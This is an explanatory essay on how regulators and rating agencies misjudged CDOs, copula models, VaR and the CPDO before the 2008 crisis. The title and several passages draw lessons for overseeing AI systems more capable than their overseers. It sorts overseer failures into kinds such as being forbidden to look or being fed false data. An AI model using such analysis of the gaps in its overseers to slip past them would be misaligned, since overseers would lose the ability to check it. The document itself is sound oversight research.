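# How regulators lost their understanding of complex finance before the 2008 crisis, and what it suggests about overseeing superhuman AI

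## The products, the risk models and the people meant to check them

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began with defaults on American subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. It became the worst in the United States since the Great Depression and spread to banks in many other countries. Banks had turned the loans into complex securities, which they sold around the world or kept. Three groups were responsible for judging those securities and the risks the banks were running: the banks' own directors, the private agencies that rated the securities, and the supervisors, the public officials and agencies that examine financial firms and can demand changes.

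The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress appointed to investigate the causes of the crisis, concluded that key American agencies lacked "a clear grasp of the financial system" they oversaw. It also concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. More expertise would fix only the first of these faults. The difference matters when designing oversight of any party that knows more than its overseer, which would include AI systems more capable than the people checking them. To tell the two faults apart in a particular case, a reader needs to know roughly how the products worked, what the risk models measured and who was responsible for what.

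### Pooling and tranching

A bank that makes a mortgage can keep it and collect the payments for decades, or sell it. Securitisation is a way of selling many loans at once. The bank moves the loans into a separate legal entity, which sells investors claims on the payments. If every claim is an equal share of the pool, each one is as risky as the average loan. Bankers made some claims safer than others by ranking them, and each ranked claim is called a tranche. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses on the pool, and a higher tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out everything below it.

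*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10 percent chance of default, and pays $1 if it doesn't default and nothing if it does. The bonds are pooled to back two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, chance of default. If they are perfectly correlated, the bonds always default together, so the senior claim is as risky as a single bond.

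| Claim | Fails when | Chance of failure, independent defaults | Chance of failure, perfectly correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | either bond defaults | 19% | 10% |
| Senior | both bonds default | 1% | 10% |

The expected loss on the whole pool is 20 cents in both columns. Tranching moves losses between investors without reducing them, so the safety of the senior claim depends on how correlated the defaults are. On the definition of correlation that Coval and his co-authors use, the senior claim's chance of failure rises in a straight line, 0.01 + 0.09ρ, as the correlation ρ goes from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8 percent, nearly three times the figure for independent bonds.

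Adding bonds strengthens the effect. With three independent bonds and three claims, the top claim fails 0.1 percent of the time and the middle claim 2.8 percent, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any bond in the pool. Bankers could also repeat the procedure on the junior claims. The junior claim in the two-bond example fails 19 percent of the time. If a banker pools it with an identical junior claim from another pair of bonds and ranks the two again, the new senior claim fails only 3.6 percent of the time, provided all the defaults are independent.

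### CDOs, super-senior tranches and credit default swaps

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a securitisation whose pool consists of bonds, loans or tranches of other securitisations. The CDOs that mattered most in the crisis held tranches of mortgage-backed securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) describes a typical mortgage-backed security as having 80 percent of its value in tranches with the top rating, AAA, and only 3 percent in tranches rated BBB, with another 2 percent beneath them. Such a BBB tranche starts to lose money when losses on the mortgages pass 2 percent, and it is worthless at 5 percent. These tranches were hard to sell, so bankers pooled BBB tranches from many securities into a CDO, and in the report's example 76 percent of the new CDO was rated AAA. The Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes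 a banker who told a conference that "we created the investor" for the unwanted tranches. The justification for the new ratings was that the pool was diversified, so if one mortgage security went bad, the next supposedly had only a small chance of going bad too. The mortgage securities turned out to be highly correlated, and small errors in estimating that correlation could invalidate a CDO's rating.

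Many CDOs had a super-senior tranche that ranked above the AAA tranche and took losses last. *What's a Super-Senior Tranche?* (Salmon 2008) gives an example in which the first $80 million of payments from a pool is safe enough for a AAA rating. The bank sells part of that AAA claim, and the buyers bear the shortfall until payments have dropped by $25 million. The part the bank keeps is safer than AAA, at least on the assumptions behind the rating. Some banks called this "quadruple-A" risk, although no such rating exists, and were comfortable enough to leave it unhedged. Several of the largest CDO arrangers, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, kept super-senior tranches on their own books.

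A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named debt defaults. It works much like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the debt, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Glossary*. Investors used swaps to protect their CDO tranches, and the insurance group AIG was the most notable seller. Bankers also used swaps to build synthetic CDOs, which held swaps on mortgage securities instead of the securities themselves. This let them create new exposure to the same mortgages without anyone making another loan.

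A collateral call is a demand for cash or securities as cover when a contract moves against one side. It can come before any default, so a firm that sold protection on a tranche could run out of cash even if the tranche never defaulted. Suppose the firm sold protection on a $100 million tranche whose market price then fell to $90 million. If the contract allowed it, the buyer could demand $10 million at once, even if every borrower in the pool was still paying. Many contracts also allowed collateral calls when a rating agency downgraded the seller or the security. In 2008 a downgrade exposed the bond insurer MBIA to $4.5 billion of collateral demands and $2.9 billion of termination payments.

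### Value at risk

Banks held thousands of positions, and senior people wanted a summary. Value at risk (VaR) provided one. It is the loss that a model predicts a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $1 million. *Risk Measurement* (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996) gives the multiplier for a 1 percent probability as 2.326, so the one-day VaR is about $2.3 million. For a ten-day VaR, an analyst multiplies this by the square root of ten, about 3.16, and gets roughly $7.4 million.

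The VaR figure marks where the worst 1 percent of outcomes begins, but it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point could be. Practitioners knew this in the 1990s. *Value at Risk (A)* (Glasserman, 1999) quotes Goldman Sachs analysts who regarded their VaR as a loss to expect about once a year and warned against reading it as a worst case. The people most likely to rely on VaR alone were also the furthest from the positions. Linsmeier and Pearson write that traders and front-line risk managers would look at many other measures as well, and that only senior management, in its oversight role, would ever use VaR alone.

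Supervisors came to rely on VaR too. At the banks' request, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of supervisors from twelve countries, agreed to let banks use their own internal models to set part of their required capital. Capital is what a firm owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) requires a 99 percent VaR over ten days, at least one year of past data, and capital of at least three times the average VaR of the previous sixty business days. For the portfolio above, that minimum would be about $22 million if its VaR held steady.

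Many banks complained that a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee kept it because it already knew of several weaknesses in such models. Extreme price moves are more common than the bell curve implies, correlations can change abruptly, and models handle exceptional events poorly and simplify complex instruments. The Committee also recognised that a model using a short span of data from a long calm period could produce a very low measure of risk. Its main check was backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with what then happened. But if a model's 99 percent loss estimate is sound, losses should exceed it on only two or three of 250 trading days, so backtesting over a quiet year gives little evidence of how the model would perform in a bad one.

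### Who checked what

The board of directors was the check closest to a bank's risk-taking. Directors answer to shareholders for how the firm is managed, and they relied largely on summaries prepared by the firm's own staff to understand its trading risk.

The rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, judged how likely a security was to default or how much an investor should expect to lose on it. Moody's benchmark for its highest rating was an expected loss of less than $16 over five years on a $1 million bond. Many investors relied on ratings because they lacked the staff and loan-by-loan data to judge the securities themselves. Since the 1970s, bond issuers rather than investors had chosen and paid the agencies. By 2006, rating structured products brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue. Regulators also used ratings to help set how much capital banks had to hold. From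 2001, American banks needed five times as much capital against a BBB-rated mortgage security as against one rated AAA or AA.

Public oversight in the United States was split among almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state ones. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the pieces had accumulated over 150 years, often in response to earlier crises. The main supervisors for present purposes were these:

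| Supervisor | Firms it oversaw |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies (the parents of banks) and nearly 900 state-chartered banks |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Nearly 1,700 national banks |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | About 820 savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, and the companies that owned them, AIG among them |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities dealers and, from 2004, the five largest investment banks as whole groups, by the banks' consent |
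| State insurance supervisors | Insurance companies, through as many as 55 state and territorial authorities |

A fifth federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insured deposits and supervised over 5,200 mostly smaller institutions. Several of these agencies could each oversee a different part of the same large financial group. Congress had confirmed that arrangement in 1999, partly, according to GAO, so that each agency wouldn't have to develop expertise in every branch of finance. As a result, no agency was responsible for assessing risk across the whole system. A law passed in 2000 also left most derivatives that large firms traded privately with one another, including credit default swaps, largely unregulated.

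### The crisis in outline

Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. In June 2007 two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed because of losses on mortgage securities, and from July the rating agencies began downgrading such securities in bulk. Over 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14 percent of those it had first rated AAA. Banks wrote off huge sums, and lenders grew wary of one another because nobody outside a firm could tell what it held. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, which had to renew much of its borrowing every night, nearly failed and agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. In September the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and the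 Federal Reserve rescued AIG, which could not meet its collateral calls. Many borrowers could no longer raise money in the credit markets. In October Congress authorised $700 billion to support financial institutions, and the economy went into a deep recession.

### Five ways for an overseer to fail

The common verdict that "the regulators did not understand" combines several failures that call for different remedies. The following sections classify cases by five kinds of failure.

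An overseer may be forbidden to look. In 2006, Congress passed a law that gave the SEC its first real oversight of rating agencies but expressly barred it from regulating "the procedures and methodologies" behind the ratings. The SEC therefore could not demand a better model, however able its staff were.

Another kind of overseer has access but is *not looking*. The Commission found that financial institutions bought and sold mortgage securities "they never examined" or did not care to examine. Such an overseer may end up ignorant through lack of effort, and nobody learns whether an honest attempt would have succeeded.

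An overseer who is *looking but unable to judge* has access and makes the effort, but still cannot work out independently whether the firm's account is right. The comprehension gap is the distance between what such an overseer can work out and what the firm knows or can do. This kind of failure most resembles the problem of supervising a more capable AI system. It is also the hardest to establish afterwards, because officials who did not try have good reason to claim that the subject was too difficult.

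Overseers may also be *given false information*. The Commission found that firms hid borrowing by "window dressing" their published reports. This category excludes cases where a bank believes in its own wrong model, because the bank is then mistaken too.

Finally, an overseer may be *judging rightly but not acting*, because it lacks either the will or the power to compel. In its chapter on the last years of the boom, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that supervisors recognised early that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but that they "reacted weakly". Elsewhere it describes policy makers who believed that risk had been spread widely when it had been concentrated. Both accounts can be true of different people in different years, which is a reason to classify particular overseers at particular dates and to be wary of judging "the regulators" as a body.

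The SEC's programme for the investment banks shows how much can depend on the classification. At the end of 2007 the five firms in it held between $26 and $34 of assets for every dollar of capital, against about $13 at the largest commercial banking groups. GAO blames weak authority, because the programme was voluntary and the SEC's only means of forcing a change was to expel a firm. The Commission rejects that defence and holds that the SEC could have required more capital. Expulsion was probably a more serious threat than GAO allows, because the banks believed they needed a group-wide supervisor to keep operating in Europe. Days before Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks. If he meant it, the SEC's leadership had misjudged the danger, and stronger powers would not have helped unless someone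 there had seen a reason to use them.

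## Mortgage CDOs and the rating agencies' models

The rating agencies were better equipped than any other overseer to judge a mortgage CDO. They had information that most investors lacked, and they were paid to use models built for the purpose. Yet most of the mortgage CDO tranches that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later failed to repay investors in full.

Part of the explanation is that rating CDOs was harder than rating corporate bonds, the work on which the agencies had built their reputation. An analyst who rates a company's bonds can look at that company alone. For a CDO, the analyst also has to estimate how likely many bonds are to default together, and small errors matter. Coval and colleagues reproduce the historical figures in Fitch's model, which put the yearly default rate at 0.02 percent for AAA corporate bonds and 0.75 percent for BBB-, the lowest of the ten "investment grade" ratings.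 An error of three-quarters of a percentage point can therefore lead an analyst to confuse the highest investment-grade rating with the lowest.

### The Gaussian copula

All three large agencies offered CDO software that used some version of the Gaussian copula. A copula is a mathematical device for combining separate probabilities into a joint one, and "Gaussian" means that this one uses the bell curve. The simplest version works as follows:

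1. The analyst gives each bond a probability of default, p. For a CDO of mortgage securities, Moody's took this from the rating each security already had.
2. The computer draws a random number M from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M stands for conditions that affect every bond, such as the state of the economy. The computer then draws a separate number Zᵢ for the luck of each bond i.
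3. It combines the two into a score for each bond, Xᵢ = √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢ. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two bonds' scores.
4. A bond defaults if its score falls in the lowest p of the bell curve. For p = 5 percent, the cut-off is −1.645.
5. The computer adds up the losses, after allowing for whatever investors recover from defaulted bonds, and charges them to the tranches from the bottom up. It repeats the exercise many thousands of times and counts how often each tranche loses money.

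Changing ρ changes how defaults cluster but leaves each bond's chance of default at p. For a given M, the share of a large pool that defaults is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x. If p is 5 percent and ρ is 0.2, about 3.3 percent of the bonds default in average conditions (M = 0) and about 20 percent default in bad ones (M = −2). Conditions at least that bad occur 2.3 percent of the time. If ρ is 0.6 instead, those shares are 0.5 percent and 44 percent. A senior tranche loses money only when conditions are bad, so its rating depends heavily on ρ.

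The same arithmetic shows why ρ is hard to estimate from experience. In average conditions the highly correlated pool has fewer defaults than the less correlated one, so a run of good years can make the more dangerous pool look safer. The record of subprime lending came mostly from good years. Lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and national house prices had not fallen since the Great Depression. The agencies therefore based their correlations partly on historical data and partly on assumptions.

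### How small errors grow

To test how much the inputs mattered, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and paid half its face value if it did, which would earn it a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade. They set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. Each pool's junior tranche took losses up to 6 percent of the pool's face value, the mezzanine tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared, a CDO made of other CDOs' tranches, and divided it into tranches at the same two points.

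With these inputs, the mezzanine tranches received a BBB- rating. In the CDO-squared built from them, everything above the first 6 percent of losses received a AAA rating. The table shows the ratings when one input changes at a time.

| Tranche | Original inputs | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
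| CDO mezzanine | BBB- | BB- | B+ | B+ | CCC | CC |
| CDO senior | AAA | A+ | BBB- | AAA | A+ | BBB- |
| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | B+ | C | BBB- | below the scale | below the scale |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B- |

Raising the default probability from 5 to 7.5 percent would lower the rating of the underlying bonds by two notches, from BB+ to BB-, and that of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche by nine. At a default probability of 10 percent, that mezzanine tranche would lose half its expected payoff, while the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO would lose only 0.01 percent. The danger came mainly from pooling a second time, as a CDO made of mortgage-backed securities already did.

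The failure rate depends on how "correlation" is defined. In the simulation, the ordinary mezzanine tranche fails 2.07 percent of the time. The copula formula above gives about 9 percent when ρ is 0.20, which would mean a rating about three notches lower. The simulated figures fit the formula if 0.20 is the weight of M in each bond's score, but then the correlation between two bonds is only 0.04. The simulation also understated the risk of the CDO-squared in one respect, because it kept the correlation between pools at zero, while real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices.

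Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* gives a simpler example, adapted from Robert Pozen's book *Too Big to Save*, in which 100 mortgages each have an independent 5 percent chance of default. The tenth tranche of this pool pays $1 if no more than nine mortgages default and nothing otherwise, so it fails 2.8 percent of the time. Pooling 100 such tranches, each from a different set of mortgages, and dividing the new pool in the same way creates a CDO whose tenth tranche fails only 0.05 percent of the time.

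Suppose the true default rate on the mortgages is 6 percent. The tenth tranche of a mortgage pool then fails 7.8 percent of the time, and the tenth tranche of the CDO fails about 25 percent of the time, some 450 times as often as the banker thought. The jump is so large because the CDO tranche fails when ten or more of the CDO's 100 components fail. At the lower default rate, the banker expects about three failures and ten would be very rare, but at 6 percent the expected number is nearly eight, so ten is not unusual.

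Real AAA tranches had more protection than this. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described a typical mortgage CDO in which losses had to exceed 24 percent before they reached the AAA tranche. If 100 components were independent and each had a 7.8 percent chance of failing, the chance that 25 or more would fail would be well under one in a million. Under those assumptions, the objection is right, and the jump to 25 percent exaggerates the danger to a real AAA investor.

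But the CDO's heavily protected top tranche was still backed by BBB mortgage tranches that became worthless once mortgage losses reached 5 percent. In April 2007 Moody's projected losses of 6 to 8 percent on most pools of subprime loans made in 2006. The comparison is rough because surplus interest gave many real deals some extra protection. Still, losses at that level across the country could wipe out the BBB tranches of most pools at once, and a 24 percent cushion gives little protection when most of the CDO's holdings fail together.

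### The downgrades

The securities issued in 2006 are a fair test of whether thick protection was enough. Of those that Moody's had rated, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted how many Moody's later downgraded and how many missed at least some promised principal repayments.

| Issued in 2006, by original rating | Downgraded | Missed some principal |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities, AAA | about 80% | just under 10% |
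| Mortgage securities, BBB | over 90% | over 80% |
| Mortgage CDOs, AAA | over 90% | over 80% |
| Mortgage CDOs, BBB | over 90% | over 90% |

Thick protection against losses worked fairly well for the AAA tranches of the mortgage securities. Most lost their AAA rating, but few had missed principal payments by a 2010 count. The protection hardly worked for the CDOs, whose AAA tranches did almost as badly as their BBB tranches, as happens when nearly all the components fail together.

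The downgrades were also unusually steep. Moody's average downgrade of structured securities was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, compared with an average rating change of 1.8 notches in the corporate bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002. Of 30 AAA tranches in mortgage and other asset-backed CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to "junk", meaning below investment grade. On a single day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to a Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

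### Bad assets that buyers cannot find

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) argue that even perfect estimates from the rating agencies might not be enough to protect buyers. They describe a market in which a seller can cheat buyers who know the correct probabilities and can see the make-up of every product.

Their argument relies on the fact that some problems are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the answer takes much longer. With numbers of a thousand digits, no ordinary computer can do this using known methods.

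In their market, a seller holds many classes of loans, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. Each loan in the other classes has a 50% chance of defaulting. The seller then creates many products from these loans. Each product draws on loans from several classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of those loans default.

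Suppose a product contains 100 loans and pays unless more than 65 default. With no lemons, about 50 loans default, give or take 5, and the product fails about 0.1 percent of the time. If the seller includes 30 lemons, it fails about 45 percent of the time. Lemons would do little damage if an honest seller scattered them at random across products, but a dishonest seller concentrates them in some products and leaves the rest looking slightly better than average. Arora and colleagues call this a "booby trap".

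Buyers could expose the trap by finding a group of products that draws on a particular group of loan classes more often than chance would explain. But they don't know which groups to compare, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 classes from 1,000, so no one can try them all. Faster methods can find some traps, but computer scientists know of no workable method for a wide range of sizes. Many of them conjecture that none exists, though no one has proved it.

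If the conjecture is true, a buyer with unlimited computing power could check the products and trade safely, while a real buyer could lose more than if the seller had never repackaged the loans. The loss is smaller for ordinary tranches than for these all-or-nothing products, because one loan's default cannot cost the tranches more than the loan itself. If the seller pools the products a second time, the gap between the two buyers widens again.

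There is little reason to think this is what went wrong in 2007. The model is deliberately simple, and its results hold for very large numbers of assets. It also needs the same assets, or very similar ones, to appear in several products, which is common in synthetic CDOs but unusual for ordinary mortgages. Arora and colleagues concede that it may never be possible to tell from historical data whether any seller did this. They establish a possible limit on oversight that would remain even if the overseer had full access, honest data and a correct model.

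The limit depends on the seller choosing the structure. Zuckerman (2019) showed in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* that the problem largely disappears if a regulator fixes in advance which slots feed which products, even if the seller still decides which loan goes in which slot. The required pattern is an "expander graph", in which any small set of slots feeds nearly as many different products as possible, so the seller cannot concentrate the lemons. If each slot feeds d products, and any small set of n slots feeds at least (d − Δ)n different ones, the seller's gain from placing the lemons cleverly is at most 2Δ/d of a simple upper bound, or 5 percent of it when d = 40 and Δ = 1. A buyer can easily check that the seller used the prescribed pattern, even though testing an arbitrary pattern for traps may be infeasible.

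Zuckerman allows for loans that all depend on the wider economy, which makes his result more realistic than the one it answers. However, his design protects buyers only from a seller who places loans dishonestly. If nearly all the loans are bad, their placement makes no difference, so the design would not have saved the CDOs of 2006. It is more interesting as a way to oversee a party that knows more than the overseer, because the regulator permits only structures that are easy to check instead of trying to understand whatever the firm might build.

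A similar result holds for networks of banks. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston proved in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) that working out which banks will fail after a shock can be computationally intractable when banks hold swaps on one another's debt. If only those who own the debt may buy swaps on it, a fast algorithm gives a good approximation.

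### What the agencies chose to overlook

The agencies fell short long before they reached any limit of this kind. Some of their ignorance was unavoidable, because in 2005 nobody had data on how millions of subprime loans would perform in a national fall in house prices. But they also made ordinary mistakes, such as the bug that led Moody's to give AAA ratings to another product, the constant proportion debt obligation.

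Analysts could still find out how much the ratings depended on the figures they lacked. Coval and colleagues quote a March 2007 conference call in which the investment firm First Pacific Advisors questioned Fitch about its model. Fitch's staff said the model relied on house prices rising by a few percent a year, as they had for fifty years. If prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period, they said, the models "would break down completely", and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. Analysts could see that a rating with this weakness was not AAA in the usual sense, even without predicting the fall. Coval and colleagues suggest that the agencies could have treated their inputs as uncertain and averaged over the plausible values. This would have required no new data, but it would have produced far fewer AAA securities to sell.

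Moody's also had a forecast from within its own corporate group. In October 2006, nine months before the mass downgrades, its sister company Moody's Economy.com published a report in which its chief economist, Mark Zandi, said the odds were high that national house prices would fall in 2007. He expected crashes of 10 percent or more in nearly 20 metropolitan areas.

The best evidence that the agencies' problem went beyond weak models comes from comparing the models with the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They built a simple Gaussian copula model to estimate what share of each CDO deserved a AAA rating. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the output of the agency's model, so the agency's model was fairly standard. But its output had a correlation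 of only 0.49 with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

The agency had adjusted the model's results, and 84 percent of the adjustments made the AAA tranche larger. The average adjustment added 12.1 percent of the CDO to the AAA tranche. The agency added the most to the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, 42.6 percent of the deal qualified for a AAA rating under the model, but the agency rated 69.4 percent AAA. In the top fifth, the average adjustment was about zero.

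Adjusting a model's output can be reasonable, because an experienced analyst may know something the model leaves out, and rating committees existed partly to use such knowledge. Griffin and Tang checked whether the CDO manager's experience, insurance or other protections could explain the adjustments, and found that they could not. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades later, the opposite of what good judgement would produce.

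The agency had relaxed its standard as well. Griffin and Tang report in the version they published in 2012 that 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. They calculate that, with both the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches had on average only enough protection for a BBB rating. If the agency had followed its own model and rules, it would have warned investors of much more risk, even without understanding mortgages any better.

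Competition is the most likely motive. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* examines CDOs that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated. The two agencies often disagreed about default correlations, and even about the quality of the assets, yet they typically gave AAA ratings to tranches of the same size. Each agency adjusted its results upwards when the other's assumptions were more lenient.

Internal papers show that Moody's was under the same pressure. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, from its January 2017 settlement with Moody's, quotes a March 2004 memorandum warning that the firm "may not be able to compete" in synthetic CDOs under its existing AAA standard. The following month a committee approved a looser limit on expected losses, partway between the published limits for AAA and the next rating down, and decided not to announce it formally. Moody's extended the looser limit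 to other CDOs by 2005. The committee had a technical argument for the change, because the published AAA limit was much stricter than the historical record of AAA corporate bonds, but the decision not to publish the change suggests that this was not the only reason for it.

The looser limit made a difference of only about half a notch, so by itself it explains little of the collapse. The ratings of the mortgage securities contained a larger error. Moody's told investors that these ratings reflected expected losses, but from 2001 it used a tool that did not calculate expected losses for any tranche below AAA. By 2006, managers were discussing how to fix this, and they hoped to change the protection required for each rating as little as possible. According to the Department of Justice, a senior manager wrote in October 2007 that a first check "shows that our ratings are 4 notches off". Moody's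 CDO analysts used these ratings as inputs. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, a two-notch error in the ratings of the underlying bonds was enough to lower a CDO-squared tranche from AAA to BBB-.

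## Standard and Poor's and the constant proportion debt obligation

Griffin and Tang could measure how far an agency's ratings departed from its model, but not what its analysts knew when they approved the ratings. An Australian court established what the analysts knew in the case of one product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a new investment from the bank ABN Amro. Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated it AAA in 2006. Local councils in New South Wales bought some, lost nearly all the money they had invested and sued. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot used internal emails and modelling records to reconstruct how S&P reached the rating. An appeal court largely confirmed her findings in 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes her judgment as probably the first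 against a rating agency for misleading conduct and negligence.

### A bet on two indices

An investor in a CPDO was in effect selling credit default swaps, which insure against default, on two indices, the CDX in North America and the iTraxx in Europe. Each index covered 125 investment-grade companies. The yearly price of this insurance is called the spread, and traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At a spread of 36 basis points, someone who insures $10 million of debt receives $36,000 a year.

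For every dollar invested, a CPDO could sell insurance on up to $15 of debt. At that limit, an annual premium of 36 basis points (0.36 percent) brought in 5.4 percent of the investment a year, on top of the interest on the investor's cash. The first notes promised interest two percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to one another, so the CPDO's income exceeded the promised interest and the fees.

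Leverage also multiplied the losses. When spreads rise, insurance already sold at the old price loses market value, so a CPDO could fail even if no company in the indices defaulted. In *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations (CPDOs)*, Cont and Jessen (2012) calculate that at full leverage a rise of 15 basis points cost a CPDO almost 10 percent of its value, while the default of one company in the indices cost 3.6 percent.

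After a loss, the CPDO took on more risk. Its target leverage was roughly

multiplier × (value of future obligations − net value) ÷ (spread × years remaining),

up to the cap of 15, so a fall in net value pushed leverage up. ABN Amro's own staff compared this to a gambler who doubles the bet after each loss and can usually "bet yourself out of the hole". If the CPDO earned enough to cover everything it still owed, it "cashed in" and stopped taking risk. If its net value fell below 10 percent of the original investment, it "cashed out" and returned what was left, less fees. The Australian notes started at 15 times leverage and stayed there until they cashed out.

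The strategy relied on spreads drifting back towards a long-run average. If spreads rise by 15 basis points and stay there, the CPDO loses almost 10 percent at once, but its new contracts earn an extra 2.25 percent a year, which repays the loss in four or five years, or sooner if spreads fall back. If spreads keep climbing, new losses arrive before the extra income has repaid the old ones.

### Fitting the inputs to the rating

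To rate the notes, S&P simulated about 100,000 possible ten-year paths for spreads and defaults. A AAA rating required the notes to miss a payment in fewer than 0.728 percent of them. The spread S followed an equation that Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, set out as

d log S = κ(θ − log S) dt + σ dW.

The first term pulls the spread towards its long-run level, θ, at speed κ. The second adds random shocks, whose size depends on the volatility, σ. Someone also has to choose the starting spread.

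ABN Amro knew roughly how S&P would rate the CPDO, because S&P had rated other products for the bank and two former S&P employees now worked there. According to Euromoney's *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry*, those two were the executives mainly responsible for dealing with S&P on the rating. The bank ran the simulations itself, found inputs that brought the failure rate under 0.728 percent, and pressed S&P to adopt them.

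| Input | Evidence at the time | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's choice for the first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | about 28% since the indices began | 25% | 15% |
| Long-run average spread | a little over 50 basis points since the indices began | 100 | 40 for one year, then 80 for nine |
| Starting spread | about 36 basis points | 36 | 36 |
| Speed of return to average | – | 40% | 40% |

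S&P's initial assumptions were more cautious than ABN Amro's. It had assumed 35 percent volatility for a similar product on the same indices, and had estimated the long-run spread at 72 basis points. With either figure and the bank's other inputs, the notes would not have qualified for a AAA rating.

ABN Amro then told S&P in five written communications that the actual volatility had averaged 15 percent. The true figure was nearly double that, and Jagot could not establish where the bank's number came from. S&P believed the bank and did not check the number. Jagot held that S&P could easily have done so by calculating the standard deviation of the daily changes in the indices, and that any competent agency would have.

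The false figure made the bank's proposed volatility of 25 percent look conservative. It also undermined an attempt at caution by S&P's rating committee. The committee thought a long-run spread of 100 basis points was too high, since spreads had been at 40 or below for some time, and asked for a case closer to actual conditions. The analysts supplied one with lower spreads and 15 percent volatility, which they thought was equally realistic. S&P thus ended up with a lower volatility, more favorable to the product, than the bank had asked for.

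With a long-run average of 80 basis points and κ at 0.4, the equation eventually produces spreads above about 110 basis points only about 2.3 percent of the time if volatility is 15 percent. The level exceeded that often rises to 142 basis points if volatility is 28 percent and 162 if it is 35 percent. S&P's simulations therefore contained very few of the large rises that could destroy the notes.

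Even with 15 percent volatility, the notes only just passed the AAA test. S&P assumed that spreads would tend towards 40 basis points for one year and 80 for the next nine. In its own modelling, the notes failed the test if the low period lasted two years. Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year over two, apart from the rating it produced, and called the distinction "arbitrary, irrational and unreasonable".

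The higher the long-run spread, the better for the notes, which is odd because high spreads are a sign of trouble. S&P's model exaggerated the benefit by leaving the default rate unchanged when spreads rose. Jagot could not decide whether the oddity came from the model or the product. Part of the effect was probably real, because a higher average spread also made the notes less likely to default in Cont and Jessen's model, which links defaults to spreads. Either way, assuming a high spread made the test easier, though most people would have thought it made the test more severe. At least one person at S&P thought that ABN Amro had, deliberately or not, "gamed" the model.

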